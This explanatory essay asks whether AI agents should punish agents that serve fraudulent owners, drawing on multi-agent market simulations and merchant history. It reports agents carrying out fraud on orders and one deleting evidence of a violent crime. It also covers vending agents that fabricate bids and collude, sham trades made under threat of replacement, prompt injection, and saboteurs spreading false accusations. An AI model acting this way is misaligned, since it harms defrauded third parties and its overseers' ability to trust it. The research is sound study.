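# When AI agents sanction agents that serve harmful owners: protection or vigilantism

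## What does it mean for AI agents to sanction one another?

An AI agent is a language-model system that takes actions for someone, such as buying, messaging or running code. It uses the same kind of model as a chatbot, but the software around the model runs it in a loop of planning a step, acting and observing the result. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, written for the Australian government, use this loop as the test of whether a system counts as an agent. An agent booking a trip, for example, compares the fares, picks one and pays with a stored card, whereas a chatbot drafts an itinerary and waits.

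An agent's principal, or owner, is the person or organisation it acts for. The term "principal" comes from the law of agency, which governs people who do business on someone else's behalf. Riedl and Desai (2025) point out in *AI Agents and the Law* that this law also protects third parties, who need to know whom the agent represents before deciding whether to do business with it. They argue that computer scientists have mostly modelled only the user and the agent. Another party is the provider, the company that supplies the underlying model. The way it trains the model shapes what the agent will do before any owner gives it an instruction.

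Agents of different owners can reach each other because companies have built common standards for it. According to *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), the main ones are the Model Context Protocol, which connects an agent to outside tools and data, and protocols such as Google's Agent2Agent, which let agents built on different platforms communicate and share work. An agent can pass part of its job to an agent that somebody else runs, in effect hiring it. *AgentValve* (2026) describes ERC-8004, a proposed standard whose public registries have been live on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026. Agents can use them to register an identity, leave feedback on one another and ask for an independent check of their work.

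Trade between agents already works on a small scale. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic interviewed 69 of its employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, gave each an agent and a $100 budget, and had the agents trade in a Slack channel. The agents posted listings, made offers and counteroffers, and closed deals without asking their owners for approval. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to swap the goods. However, the participants were colleagues, and Anthropic did not set the market up to be especially adversarial. Reid and colleagues consulted industry in mid-2026 and found that firms still rarely connected agents to each other by design. For example, automated negotiators already bargain with Walmart's suppliers, but the suppliers' side is still human.

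### The camera that does not exist

Suppose a buyer tells her agent to find a used camera for up to $300. The agent finds one for $280 on an online marketplace, listed by the seller's agent. The seller has no camera and has told his agent to list one, answer questions, take the payment and then stop replying. The buyer's agent asks for a photo of the serial number, receives a stock picture, and concludes that the listing is probably a fraud. Other agents on the marketplace, some also shopping for cameras, hear about it.

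The seller is a harmful principal, meaning someone who uses an agent for fraud, scams or other rule-breaking that hurts third parties. The buyer's agent is a peer agent, meaning one that deals with or observes the seller's agent but has no formal authority over it. A moderation agent that the marketplace runs would not be a peer, because it can suspend accounts. A peer sanction is a penalty that a peer agent imposes on another agent because of what it did. If the buyer's agent imposes it, the sanction comes from the party that the fraud targeted. If an agent that was not harmed imposes it, such as one shopping for a different customer, it is a third-party sanction. That agent usually acts on hearsay, since it never saw the stock picture.

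A similar fraud has occurred in simulation. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) built marketplaces of 100 agents each and let them trade for 30 simulated days. For another week, they ran 20 selected agents in each market on one of several models, with different instructions. Some of these agents were told to get money out of other traders by means such as listing items they did not own. In one of those runs, a seller listed a vacuum cleaner it did not have and accepted $150 for it. Average simulated earnings rose from $20 per agent per week under ordinary instructions to $33 under the harmful ones, and most of the increase came from goods the sellers never had.

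### What a peer can do about it

The possible responses range from walking away to attacking. The order below is rough because a report that leads to a closed account harms the seller far more than a warning that nobody heeds.

| Sanction | What it costs the seller | Can it be undone? | Who must act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusing the deal | One sale | Yes, by dealing next time | The buyer's agent alone |
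| Warning other agents | Sales to everyone who believes the warning | Partly; a retraction may not reach all who heard it | The agent, plus those who listen |
| Reporting to a human or the platform | Nothing at first, his account if the report succeeds | Usually, since the platform can reinstate him | The agent, then a person or the platform |
| Adding him to a shared blocklist | Sales wherever agents consult the list | Only if someone removes the entry and every copy updates | The list's keeper and each agent that follows it |
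| Fining him or seizing a deposit | Money | Yes, if the money is still there to return | Whoever holds the money |
| Attacking his agent or him | Service, data, possibly his other business | Often not | The attacking agent alone |

An agent can refuse or attack without anyone's help, but every response in between needs somebody else to listen, decide or hand over money.

Refusal to deal means declining to trade or work with an agent, without doing anything further to it. A refusal is a sanction only if it responds to something the agent did. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that some banks have begun to block other companies' agents from customer accounts because the banks cannot tell what the customer authorised. This is screening, since those agents had done nothing wrong. Wang and colleagues recalculated fraudsters' earnings on the assumption that a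 buyer who inspected the goods would spot the problem and walk away. The gain from harmful instructions nearly vanished, with earnings of $18.18 a week against $17.65 without them. This is only a calculation, with idealised buyers, but it suggests that a timely refusal removes most of the profit from fraud.

A warning spreads further and needs no proof. *AgentValve* cites measurements of the ERC-8004 registries showing that feedback rarely came with evidence that the two agents had dealt with each other, and that anyone could manipulate scores very cheaply. False warnings also spread without a registry. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers probed a handful of agents for two weeks in a live setting with email and chat. One of the paper's case studies describes agents sharing libel.

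An agent that reports another agent leaves the decision to someone else. It may report to its own owner, to the marketplace or, under some proposals, to a hotline built for agents. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, the agents answered routine email themselves and passed suspicious messages to their owners, which is about the mildest form of reporting.

A shared blocklist is a list of agents or owners to avoid, which many agents consult and act on. The effect of an entry depends largely on whether it names the agent or its owner. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) notes the lack of a lasting one-to-one link between the identity an agent presents and a principal who can be held to account. Where a new identity is easy to get, the owner can drop the listed agent and return with a new one, a practice known as whitewashing. Listing the owner prevents this if the list's keeper can identify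 the owner, but it also penalizes any honest agents that owner runs.

An agent can be fined only if it has something to take. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) draws on the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner set aside for a slave's business dealings and that capped the owner's liability. The paper's modern version is an escrow account. The agent must have registered capital or insurance before it trades, and damages come out of that. If the marketplace holds the deposit, a peer can only make a claim on it. A peer that instead keeps, for instance, $280 it owes the seller for an unrelated item is taking money without making a claim.

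Attacks include breaking into the seller's accounts, flooding his agent with messages until it stops working, and planting instructions in text the agent will read. The means are readily available. Reid and colleagues cite a count of 506 attempts to plant such instructions in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for agents. Those attempts were not punishments, but a punishing agent could use the same method.

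All of these sanctions differ from punishing a person because an agent has no body to confine and no fear or shame to work on. Blycha and colleagues note that sanctioning an agent after the event has no demonstrated effect on what it does next. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), which sets out graduated sanctions for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, therefore separates deterrence from containment. Sanctions can deter if the agent or its operator responds to them. If the agent keeps no memory between sessions or the operator ignores the signal, they only contain the damage, for example by limiting how fast the agent can act. In the camera case, sanctions would have to deter the seller, which they can do only if he is behind the fraud.

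### Three agents that look the same from outside

An errant agent misbehaves against its owner's wishes. Riedl and Desai call this the "errant tool" problem, and one of their examples is a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43. Genasci Smith and colleagues give more serious examples. One agent deleted a researcher's emails after she had told it to wait for her approval. In a UK government test, agents took unauthorised actions in 19 of 122 cases, including attempts to deceive real people. In the camera example, the seller would be honest, but his agent would have promised his only camera to two buyers.

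The running example is an obedient agent that does what a harmful owner tells it, which Riedl and Desai call the "bad tool" problem. Providers train their models to refuse such orders, but an owner with enough skill and hardware can run a model that never had that training. Some trained models don't refuse either. Wang and colleagues measured the share of sellers' agreed deals that went through even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than stated. With harmful instructions, that share rose from 13.9% to 55.5% for GPT-5.4, but only from 13.1% to 16.2% for the newer GPT-5.5.

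A hijacked agent has an honest owner but takes orders from an outsider. The outsider may hide instructions in a web page or message that the agent reads (prompt injection), or may pose as the owner. Shapira and colleagues documented agents that obeyed people who did not own them, and others that believed someone posing as their owner. In this case, the seller's agent would list a camera the seller has never heard of and send the money to a stranger.

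The buyer's agent sees a listing, some messages and a stock photo in each case. It cannot inspect the other agent's instructions, and Reid and colleagues warn that agents dealing with strangers lose the ability to tell confusion from an attack. In Wang and colleagues' marketplace simulation, which tested five models, ordinary instructions told agents to list only what they owned and describe it truthfully. Even so, 15.4% of the sellers' completed deals involved an unavailable or overstated item, compared with 33.4% under harmful instructions. Much of the trouble under ordinary instructions came from promising one item to several buyers. But listings for goods the seller did not have, as in the camera example, also reached the market 34 times under ordinary instructions, compared with 233 times under harmful ones.

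Which response is useful depends on why the agent is doing harm. The owner of an errant agent will probably want to hear about the problem and can correct it. Telling the owner of an obedient agent achieves nothing and may tip him off. The owner of a hijacked agent is himself a victim, so seizing his deposit punishes him for what the hijacker did.

In most experiments on peer punishment, the wrongdoer is an agent that cheats for itself, with no owner giving orders. *BazaarBench* includes harmful instructions and lets agents rate and report one another, but it measures the sellers' failures, completed deals and earnings, not how other agents punish. There is therefore little evidence on how agents treat an agent that carries out a fraudulent owner's orders, and much of what follows has to extrapolate from agents that cheat for themselves.

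### The two positions

Supporters of peer sanctions want agents to protect people other than their own owners. They think an agent that catches the camera fraud should refuse the deal, tell other agents and report the seller, and that the agents that hear of it should shun him. Leibo and colleagues go further and sketch a system modelled on medieval outlawry, in which courts withdrew the law's protection from an offender and left private individuals to punish him. An offending agent would lose its registration, other agents would have to refuse it service or risk sanctions themselves, and the rules could encourage them to seize its assets without liability. Peers in that system would act after an agent had lost its registration, whereas in a purely peer-run system they would also decide which agents had offended.

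Opponents see this as vigilantism, the punishment of supposed wrongdoers without lawful authority. They would let the buyer's agent refuse to buy the camera for its own owner's sake and tell a human what it saw. They would leave anything more to a marketplace, a regulator or a court, which can hear the seller's side and be held accountable for mistakes. On this view, agents that together shut a seller out of every market have punished him without authority, even if each refusal looks mild by itself.

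## Why might agents be better placed than authorities to stop a harmful owner?

Supporters of peer sanctions answer the charge of vigilantism by arguing that lawful authorities often act too late or cannot reach the offender at all. If the camera seller lives abroad, the buyer can report her $280 loss to the local police, but they will probably not pursue it. The marketplace can close his account, but usually only after a complaint. The buyer's agent, by contrast, had doubts about the stock photo before she paid.

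It was also the only other party that saw the photo. Much of a dishonest agent's conduct happens in private messages. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated market, agents run competing vending machines and send one another emails that only the named recipient receives. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) examined 2,583 of these emails from agents running on 13 models in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, and classed 12.6% as false, manipulative, collusive or threatening.

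However, an agent that is lied to doesn't necessarily recognise the lie. Li and colleagues had to compare the emails with the simulator's own records to find out which claims were false. Seeing misconduct first also doesn't make an agent good at stopping it. The odds of a misaligned reply were 1.65 times as high when the other agent had sent a misaligned email first.

A peer can also act at the moment of the offence. In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), six agents ran the farms, roasters and shops of a simulated coffee trade. In one experiment, both roasters were told that the board wanted $20,000 of revenue in 30 days, would replace them if they missed the target, and left the method to them. GPT-6 Astra, which ran one roaster, proposed that the two rivals sell each other 30 kg of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, so that each could book $30,000 of revenue without any real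 business. Inflated trades went ahead in all three runs when Kimi K3.1 Pro or a second GPT-6 Astra ran the rival, and in two of three when Gemini 3.8 Flash did. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every time, and its refusal was enough to stop the trades.

Three runs per pairing is a small sample. A single refusal also does much less to stop the camera seller than to stop a sham sale, which needs a willing partner, because the camera seller only has to deceive someone and can try the next buyer. Sugiura and colleagues found that adding one sentence to the agents' instructions, either a warning about audits or a ban on fraud, also eliminated the inflated trades. That is a simpler fix than peer sanctions, but a harmful owner has no reason to apply it.

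Human supervisors may be too slow to stop a harmful owner. The legal scholar Kolt (2026) argues that monitoring and enforcement may fail against agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. A peer agent can match their speed, but it has no obvious advantage in interpreting their decisions, since it sees only what the other agent sends.

Agents can also act across borders more easily than authorities can. A court that rules against a foreign seller usually needs another country's help to collect, but an agent can decline the seller's listing without anyone's help. It can do so even if the owner is hidden or dead, as long as the owner's agent is still trying to trade.

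### Do agents carry out fraud for their owners?

Outside checks matter more if a dishonest owner's own agent won't refuse him. A fraudster who needs human staff has to find people willing to help, and many people refuse. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested how much weaker this resistance is in AI agents. Participants wrote instructions for an agent to report die rolls for them, and higher reports earned more money. In a second task, the agent reported their income for tax. Human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though the researchers paid them to comply, while AI agents carried out roughly 60% to 95%.

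The models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) are now several generations old. The other main result depends less on the model because it concerns the owners. About 95% of people were honest when they reported the die rolls themselves, but only about 15% chose full accuracy when they could set a machine's dial between accuracy and profit. Some harmful owners may therefore be people who would not have cheated in person.

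*I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) tested a much more serious order. In its scenario, an agent monitors staff messages at a fictional cryptocurrency bank. An employee writes that he has found evidence of fraud and will confront the chief executive, then tell federal investigators. Later he writes that he is stuck and bleeding in the basement. The chief executive tells the agent that he has dealt with the employee permanently and orders it to delete the employee's messages.

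Rivasseau ran the scenario ten times on each of 16 models. The agent deleted evidence in 105 of the 160 runs, and in 85 of those it first reasoned explicitly about the fraud or the violence. Twelve models obeyed in at least half their runs, while the other four, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2, never obeyed. The agent tried to get help for the employee in only 16 runs, ten of which used GPT-5.2.

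The instructions had already told the agent to delete messages that could expose the firm to civil or criminal liability, so the experiment measures obedience, which is what a harmful owner needs, and provides little evidence of what agents would do unprompted. The refusals are harder to interpret because the models might behave differently in real use. When Rivasseau asked the four models that refused whether they were in a test, Claude Sonnet 4 always answered that it was, and GPT-5.2 did so in seven of ten runs.

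This case also shows a weakness in the argument for peers. The messages were internal, so an agent working for another company would never have seen them, and the agent best placed to see the crime worked for the criminal. Peers have an advantage only where the harmful conduct reaches them, as it does in a sale.

An owner can also get fraud without ordering it. The Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* describes a study by Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School, working with the testing company Andon Labs. They had 20 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek v3.2, run a simulated vending business for a year. Each agent started with $500 and had to find suppliers, set prices and deal with complaints. It was told to maximise profit, and was neither encouraged nor forbidden to break rules.

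Some agents invented company policies to avoid processing returns, and others told customers that defects were normal product variation. Thinking also cost the agents money, and some stopped considering refund requests at all. In the runs where four agents shared a market, three formed a price cartel they named the Bay Street Triumvirate. It broke up when one member caught another undercutting the agreed prices.

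The Gazette gives examples without rates, but Li and colleagues counted misconduct in the same simulated market. Every run contained at least one misaligned email, as did 74.7% of individual agents' records. Most of these emails contained false factual claims rather than collusion. Better-performing models were no less prone to sending them, and agents running low on stock had 1.58 times the odds of doing so. Misconduct continues in newer models. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 set a record on the vending test while fabricating supplier bids and ignoring refunds.

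Nobody had asked these vending agents to lie, so they were misbehaving rather than following orders. But an owner who cares only about the year-end balance might be happy not to know about the ignored refunds.

### Ten fraudsters among a hundred

The simulation closest to the harmful-owner case, in *When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), also tested defences. It put 100 ordinary agents and 10 fraudulent ones on a social network. The fraudulent agents had instructions to deceive as many others as possible into sending money. They began with ready-made scam posts covering 28 kinds of fraud, such as fake investments and fake prizes, and could then post, comment, send private messages and plan together.

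Nearly every model went along with the fraud. Only Llama 3.1 405B refused often, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 0.3% of the time. Teams running on DeepSeek-R1 defrauded 41% of the ordinary agents, compared with 17% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet teams and 4% for GPT-4o teams. DeepSeek-R1's rate fell to 17% when the fraudsters could not plan together in private, so coordination accounted for much of its success.

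The fraudsters also succeeded more often when conversations could run longer. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 10.8% of private chats limited to five rounds and in 60.2% of those that could run to forty. This supports the argument from speed, because warning the victim early in the conversation can prevent most of the harm.

Ren and colleagues then tried three defences. The first put warning labels on fraudulent posts and private chats halfway through the run. The second used a monitoring agent, which read public activity, gave every account a risk score and removed accounts above a threshold. The third told ordinary agents to warn others, in posts and private messages, whenever they detected or fell for a scam. The results below are for fraudsters running on DeepSeek-V3.

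| Defence | Who acts | Ordinary agents defrauded | Private chats with fraudsters that ended in fraud |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Nobody | 15% | 45.8% |
| Warning labels | The platform | 10% | 50.0% |
| Blocking suspected agents | One central monitor | 3% | 6.7% |
| Sharing information | All ordinary agents | 2% | 12.5% |

The labels had little effect. The success rate in private chats rose by four points, which Ren and colleagues take as a sign that the fraudsters adapted to the warnings. But ten victims at a 50% success rate implies only about 20 chats, too few to distinguish that rise from chance. The fall from 15% to 10% is also doubtful, because the paper elsewhere gives 11% and 12% for what appears to be the same market with no defence.

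Blocking and information sharing made a much larger difference. The monitor caught about three quarters of the DeepSeek-V3 fraudsters and removed no innocent agents, though the accounts it judged differed sharply by design, because some had orders to steal and the rest did not. Information sharing worked almost as well when only half of the ordinary agents took part.

The monitor was an authority that could see all public activity and remove accounts, so the experiment gives no reason to think that peers outperform a competent platform. It does suggest that peers can do nearly as well without one, which matters for agents that meet outside any single marketplace. The successful peers only warned one another and did not fine or attack anyone, so the result is evidence for mild sanctions.

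Running the ordinary agents on a stronger model helped at least as much. In the main experiments they ran on Qwen-2.5-32B, a fairly weak model, and DeepSeek-V3 fraudsters took money from 11% of them. When the ordinary agents also ran on DeepSeek-V3, the figure was 1%. Opponents of peer sanctions can fairly cite this result, since there is much less need to punish anyone when agents reliably refuse bad deals on their owners' behalf.

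### Shutting out an agent whose owner is out of reach

An agent that refuses to deal with a fraudulent agent protects itself, but the fraudulent agent can still look for weaker victims. Leibo and colleagues sketch an outlawry scheme, which nobody has tested, that would shut the fraudulent agent out of the whole market.

1. A registrar gives each agent a lasting identity. It verifies the human operator, if there is one, through government credentials and biometrics, checks the agent's code, and may require a deposit.
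2. The registration becomes a condition of doing business. Companies that supply the underlying models check an agent's credentials, and a registry of sanctions, before they let it run. There are few such companies, which makes them easier to hold to account than millions of agents.
3. If the agent does serious harm, it loses its registration and its deposit.
4. Other agents then refuse to serve it. Any agent that serves it anyway risks a sanction of its own, a rule that carries the danger of punishing agents for mere reluctance to punish.
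5. The operator either cannot register a replacement or can register one only on probation.

Step four penalises agents that still deal with a sanctioned seller, because he can offer them a discount and some would otherwise accept it. Leibo and colleagues also describe a variant in which an agent's identity consists of its relationships, such as who supervises it and which organisation it belongs to. When the agent does harm, its supervisors are also sanctioned, though more lightly, and its colleagues may go on probation. This gives the people and agents around it a reason to watch it, but it also punishes some who did nothing wrong.

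The scheme is mainly for cases in which nobody can find the owner. Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers. Its owner dies, the agent keeps running, and years later it causes harm. A living owner can also avoid being found by hiding behind anonymous shell companies. They argue that requiring every agent to have a responsible human sponsor would not be enough, because sponsors can disappear.

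The arrest of ships is a precedent for acting against an AI agent when its owner is out of reach. A ship can do great damage in a port whose courts have no power over its owner, who may be a foreigner or a chain of shell companies. Maritime law therefore lets a claimant sue the ship itself. The court holds the ship, and if the owner does not come forward to defend it and settle the claim, the court can sell the ship or its cargo to pay the judgment. Nobody has to believe that the ship is conscious or guilty. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be a court order that seizes its operating funds or halts its core software.

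The comparison works well for the camera seller if his agent holds money. The buyer could recover her $280 from the agent's deposit without learning his name, and he would bear the loss if the deposit was his. It works less well if the agent has no funds, because a ship is valuable and hard to duplicate, while an agent's software may be worth little and easy to copy. The comparison shows how a sanction can reach an absent owner's property, but it doesn't show that peers have the authority to decide who deserves one, because courts, not rival captains, arrest ships, and they do so after hearing a claim.

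### Traders who kept cheats out

Merchants have sometimes enforced honesty by shutting out cheats where courts were slow, distant or absent. The best-known account, the economist Avner Greif's *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989), draws on letters of the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who worked around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A trader in Egypt might send goods to an agent in Sicily, who would sell them and return the proceeds but could easily lie about the price.

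According to Greif, the traders hired one another as agents and stopped hiring anyone who had cheated a member. In one case, a trader in Jerusalem was accused of embezzlement, and merchants as far away as Sicily broke off relations with him until he compensated the victim. A member who cheated a known cheat kept his good name, much as in the outlawry scheme. The historians Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie disputed this account in 2012, arguing that the traders also relied on courts and that the letters contain little evidence of collective boycotts.

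The Maghribi system depended on news travelling within a fairly small group. At the Champagne fairs of the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, merchants from distant towns might meet only once. Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast showed in a 1990 model how a private judge, whom they call the law merchant, could make exclusion work among such strangers. Before a deal, each trader pays the judge a small fee to learn whether the other has an unpaid judgment against him. If one then cheats, the victim can bring a case, and the judge awards damages. The judge cannot force anyone to pay, but he records those who don't, and they lose the trust of everyone who asks. Traders have a reason to ask even if nobody punishes them for failing to, because only those who asked can bring a case later.

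The legal scholar Lisa Bernstein described a modern example in *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992), a study of diamond dealers in New York. Dealers often handed over valuable stones on a verbal promise. Members of the Diamond Dealers Club agreed to bring disputes to its arbitrators, who kept cases private as long as the loser paid. If he didn't pay, the club displayed his picture in its trading hall and informed diamond exchanges in other countries, so he lost business around the world.

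### When does losing future trade deter a cheat?

Exclusion deters a trader if the future business he would lose is worth more than what he gains by cheating once. Let g be his profit from an honest deal and c what he takes if he cheats. Let δ be the chance, after each deal, that he will have another one, and p the chance that cheating shuts him out of all later trade. On average he can expect δ/(1 − δ) more deals. Honesty pays if

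c − g ≤ p × g × δ/(1 − δ).

The left side is the extra profit from cheating now. The right side is the future profit that he should expect to lose.

Suppose a dealer makes $20 on each camera he sells honestly, but could make $260 more by keeping the buyer's $280 and sending nothing. If δ is 0.95, he can expect 19 more sales, worth $380. If cheating is certain to get him excluded, he would lose that $380, so honesty is more profitable. If the chance of exclusion is only 50%, his expected loss is $190, so cheating is more profitable. He breaks even when the chance is about 68%.

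The same figures show why the traders pooled their information. If the cheated buyer accounted for one in fifty of the seller's future sales and she alone stopped dealing with him, he would lose $7.60. A peer sanction by a single agent barely affects a seller with many customers.

The condition also assumes that the cheat has an honest business to lose. The seller in the running example never had a camera. If he lives entirely from fraud, the threat of losing honest sales would not deter him, and exclusion would only limit how often he can steal. With a 68% chance of exclusion after each fraud, he would commit about one and a half frauds on average before being excluded, if he could not return under another name. This would protect later buyers, but not his first victim.

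The trading groups had several advantages that open networks of agents may lack. Their members had names, families and reputations they could not easily replace. They expected to trade for years, which kept δ high, whereas an owner may set up an agent for one afternoon's work. A trader who cheated usually lost the business himself, while an owner can leave his agent to take the blame. Membership was also restricted, since a dealer had to be admitted to the diamond club and a newcomer could not simply declare himself a Maghribi.

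The merchant groups also had ways to settle the facts. The diamond club had arbitrators, the law merchant in the model heard a case before recording a debt, and a Maghribi trader could compensate his victim and return. An agent can consult a registry before every deal with almost no effort, which a trader at a medieval fair could not do. But much of what it reads there may be unproven, as with the ERC-8004 registries, and no judge has heard the other side.

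## Do AI agents punish or shun wrongdoers, and does it help the honest ones?

The merchants' method works for AI agents only if they stop dealing with cheats and the honest agents benefit as a result. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, tested both conditions in a simulated market of 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3. Each agent could produce only one of three goods and benefited only from consuming the other two, so it had to barter. It lost 1 point of utility, the simulation's measure of how well off an agent is, for each unit it made and gained 3 for each unit it consumed. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or cheat by taking the goods and sending nothing back. Ng and Shen instructed every agent to maximise its own utility and told it that it had no obligation to cooperate.

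Each agent traded with seven to nine neighbours and saw a record of how its past partners had behaved. It could message its neighbours privately and post warnings for the whole market to read. For the first 50 rounds, the market contained only the 18 agents. Ng and Shen then added simple programs that cheated on every trade: four from round 51, eight from round 101 and 16 from round 151, when they made up almost half of the traders. One 200-round run allowed only communication, and seven other runs each added a rule. The table gives the average utility of the honest agents, meaning all agents other than the added cheats.

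| Rule added | How it worked | First 50 rounds (no added cheats) | Last 50 rounds (16 cheats) | All 200 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mediation | Two agents could hand a trade to a neutral program that delivered both sides | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Cutting links | Agents saw reputation scores and could drop a neighbour and request a new one | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Central regulator | A program warned, fined and suspended agents automatically | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
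| None | Agents could only communicate | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | Agents could sign a deal with a penalty for breach | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Reputation scores | Everyone saw a score based on each agent's trades | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Formal complaints | An agent could pay 1 point to accuse another before an adjudicator | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Costly punishment | An agent could pay 1 point to take 3 from any other, anonymously | 189 | 160 | 685 |

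Cutting a link is roughly what the Maghribi traders did to an embezzler. It left honest agents 12% better off than communication alone, while costly punishment left them 43% worse off. Mediation, which punishes no one, did best, leaving them 29% better off. When both sides hand a trade to the mediator, neither can cheat. Agents used mediation for 57.8% of their trades, and Ng and Shen report no cheating in the rest, which they attribute to a wary agent always being able to ask for mediation.

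In the camera case, the mediator would be an escrow service that holds the buyer's $280 until the camera arrives. A seller without a camera would get nothing, and nobody would have to decide whether he was a fraud. But the simulated mediator had an easier job because it controlled the goods and could guarantee delivery, whereas a real escrow service has to find out whether the parcel contains a working camera.

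Ng and Shen argue that costly punishment failed because each agent left it to others to pay for it. They think complaints failed because the filing fee and the fine for invalid complaints put agents off. This can't be the whole explanation. If agents had just declined to punish or complain, they should have done about as well as with communication alone. Yet the market with punishment was already 129 points behind in the first 50 rounds, before any cheats were added, and 123 points behind in the last 50.

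Having the option to punish therefore seems to have hurt honest agents from the start. They may have punished one another, and each point spent on punishment lowered the two agents' combined total by 4 points. They may also have traded less for fear of being punished. The paper doesn't report how many sanctions there were, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

Ng and Shen ran each rule only once, and another of their results suggests how much a single run can vary. When they replaced the simple cheats with language-model agents that had crude instructions to do harm, honest agents' utility under mediation rose by 14%. They suggest that these saboteurs gave honest agents more chances to trade, but the increase may be due to chance. Mediation's lead over cutting links is also about 14%, so the order of the top rules is uncertain. The deficit under costly punishment is about three times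 as large, which makes it harder to attribute to chance, at least for this model.

Nothing could deter the added cheats either, because they were programs that cheated whatever happened to them, as an agent that obeys a fraudulent owner might. Honest agents protected themselves by avoiding the cheats. Even with communication alone, the honest agents' utility fell by only 11% between the first 50 rounds and the last 50.

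### Accusations as a weapon

If agents shun traders with bad reputations, a cheat can try to give honest traders a bad reputation. Ng and Shen tested this by writing six versions of instructions for saboteur agents, which also ran on DeepSeek-V3. The saboteurs still cheated automatically on every trade, and the instructions determined what they told other agents and how they voted on the mediator's rules. In the second version, they spread generic lies, which honest agents could check against a public record of trades. Utility fell by 4.3%.

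In the sixth version, the saboteurs based their accusations on real trades. A saboteur would mention a trade between two honest agents and then tell one of them that the other was saving its best prices for someone else. The agent could confirm that the trade had happened but could not check the motive. The saboteurs sent 1,099 such messages over 150 rounds, along with 766 attractive offers on which they then cheated. Honest agents' utility fell by 13.3%. In rounds 51 to 100, when there were only four saboteurs, trades between honest agents fell from 1,912 to 1,367. The market never collapsed, because agents that still trusted each other could trade safely through the mediator.

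It isn't clear how much of this damage came from the accusations, since the false offers also wasted honest agents' goods and attention. The 13.3% loss comes from a single run and is no larger than the unexplained 14% gain. But the saboteurs are the closest this market has to agents with a harmful owner, because they were language-model agents following orders to hurt others. Their method would be easy to copy. The camera seller could have his agent tell buyers that an honest rival, who really did sell a lens last week, keeps faulty stock for first-time customers.

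### Do agents pay to punish?

Economists often study punishment with the public goods game. Players put money into a common pot, which grows, and then split it equally. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does best by keeping his money and taking a share of what the others put in. Human players tend to contribute less over time unless they can punish those who hold back.

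Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had groups of seven agents, all running on the same model, play this game for 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens a round, and the pot grew by 60% before the split. Each round, the agents chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that allowed neither. Agents in the first group had another 20 tokens to reward or punish others, and each token spent either gave another member one token or took three away. The agents couldn't talk, and their labels changed every round, so none could build a reputation.

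In the human experiment on which this game was based, players handed out 1.66 punishments for every reward. Every model rewarded more often than it punished. Llama 3.3 70B gave about 0.06 punishments per reward, and GPT-4o gave almost none. The Llama agents still cooperated well, contributing 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than the human players' 18.3.

Several reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, cooperated much less. The o1-mini agents contributed 5.4 tokens on average and chose the group with sanctions only 28% of the time. At its highest reasoning setting, o3-mini came closest to the human mix, with 0.88 punishments per reward. Its agents earned 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. The earnings figure comes from a single run, and all of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so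 newer reasoning models may behave differently.

Ng and Shen describe CoopEval, a study in which Tewolde and colleagues (2026) found that models from six families all cheated in simple games unless some mechanism restrained them. Contracts and mediation restrained them best. Contracts did much worse in Ng and Shen's own market, where signing one took several steps. Agents there completed only 2,717 trades with contracts, compared with 12,563 with communication alone.

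The other study introduced RepuNet, a 2025 system by Fu and colleagues that let agents track reputations and cut ties with cheats. Cooperation in public goods games rose from 19% to 85%. Link-cutting brought a far smaller gain in the market, 12%, because agents there were already trading productively without it.

*Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025) also found that gossip raised contributions and that adding exclusion raised them further, as in the human experiment it copied. GPT-4o agents played a public goods game in groups of four and changed partners after each round. In one version, an agent could send an anonymous note about a group member to that member's next partners. In another, the agents could also vote to exclude someone, and two votes kept that agent out for a round.

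However, the gain from exclusion appeared only after Cross and colleagues added a step prompting agents to consider their best long-term strategy. The researchers kept adding such steps until the agents behaved like people. Designers can therefore build agents that benefit from exclusion, but the result does not show that ordinary agents would.

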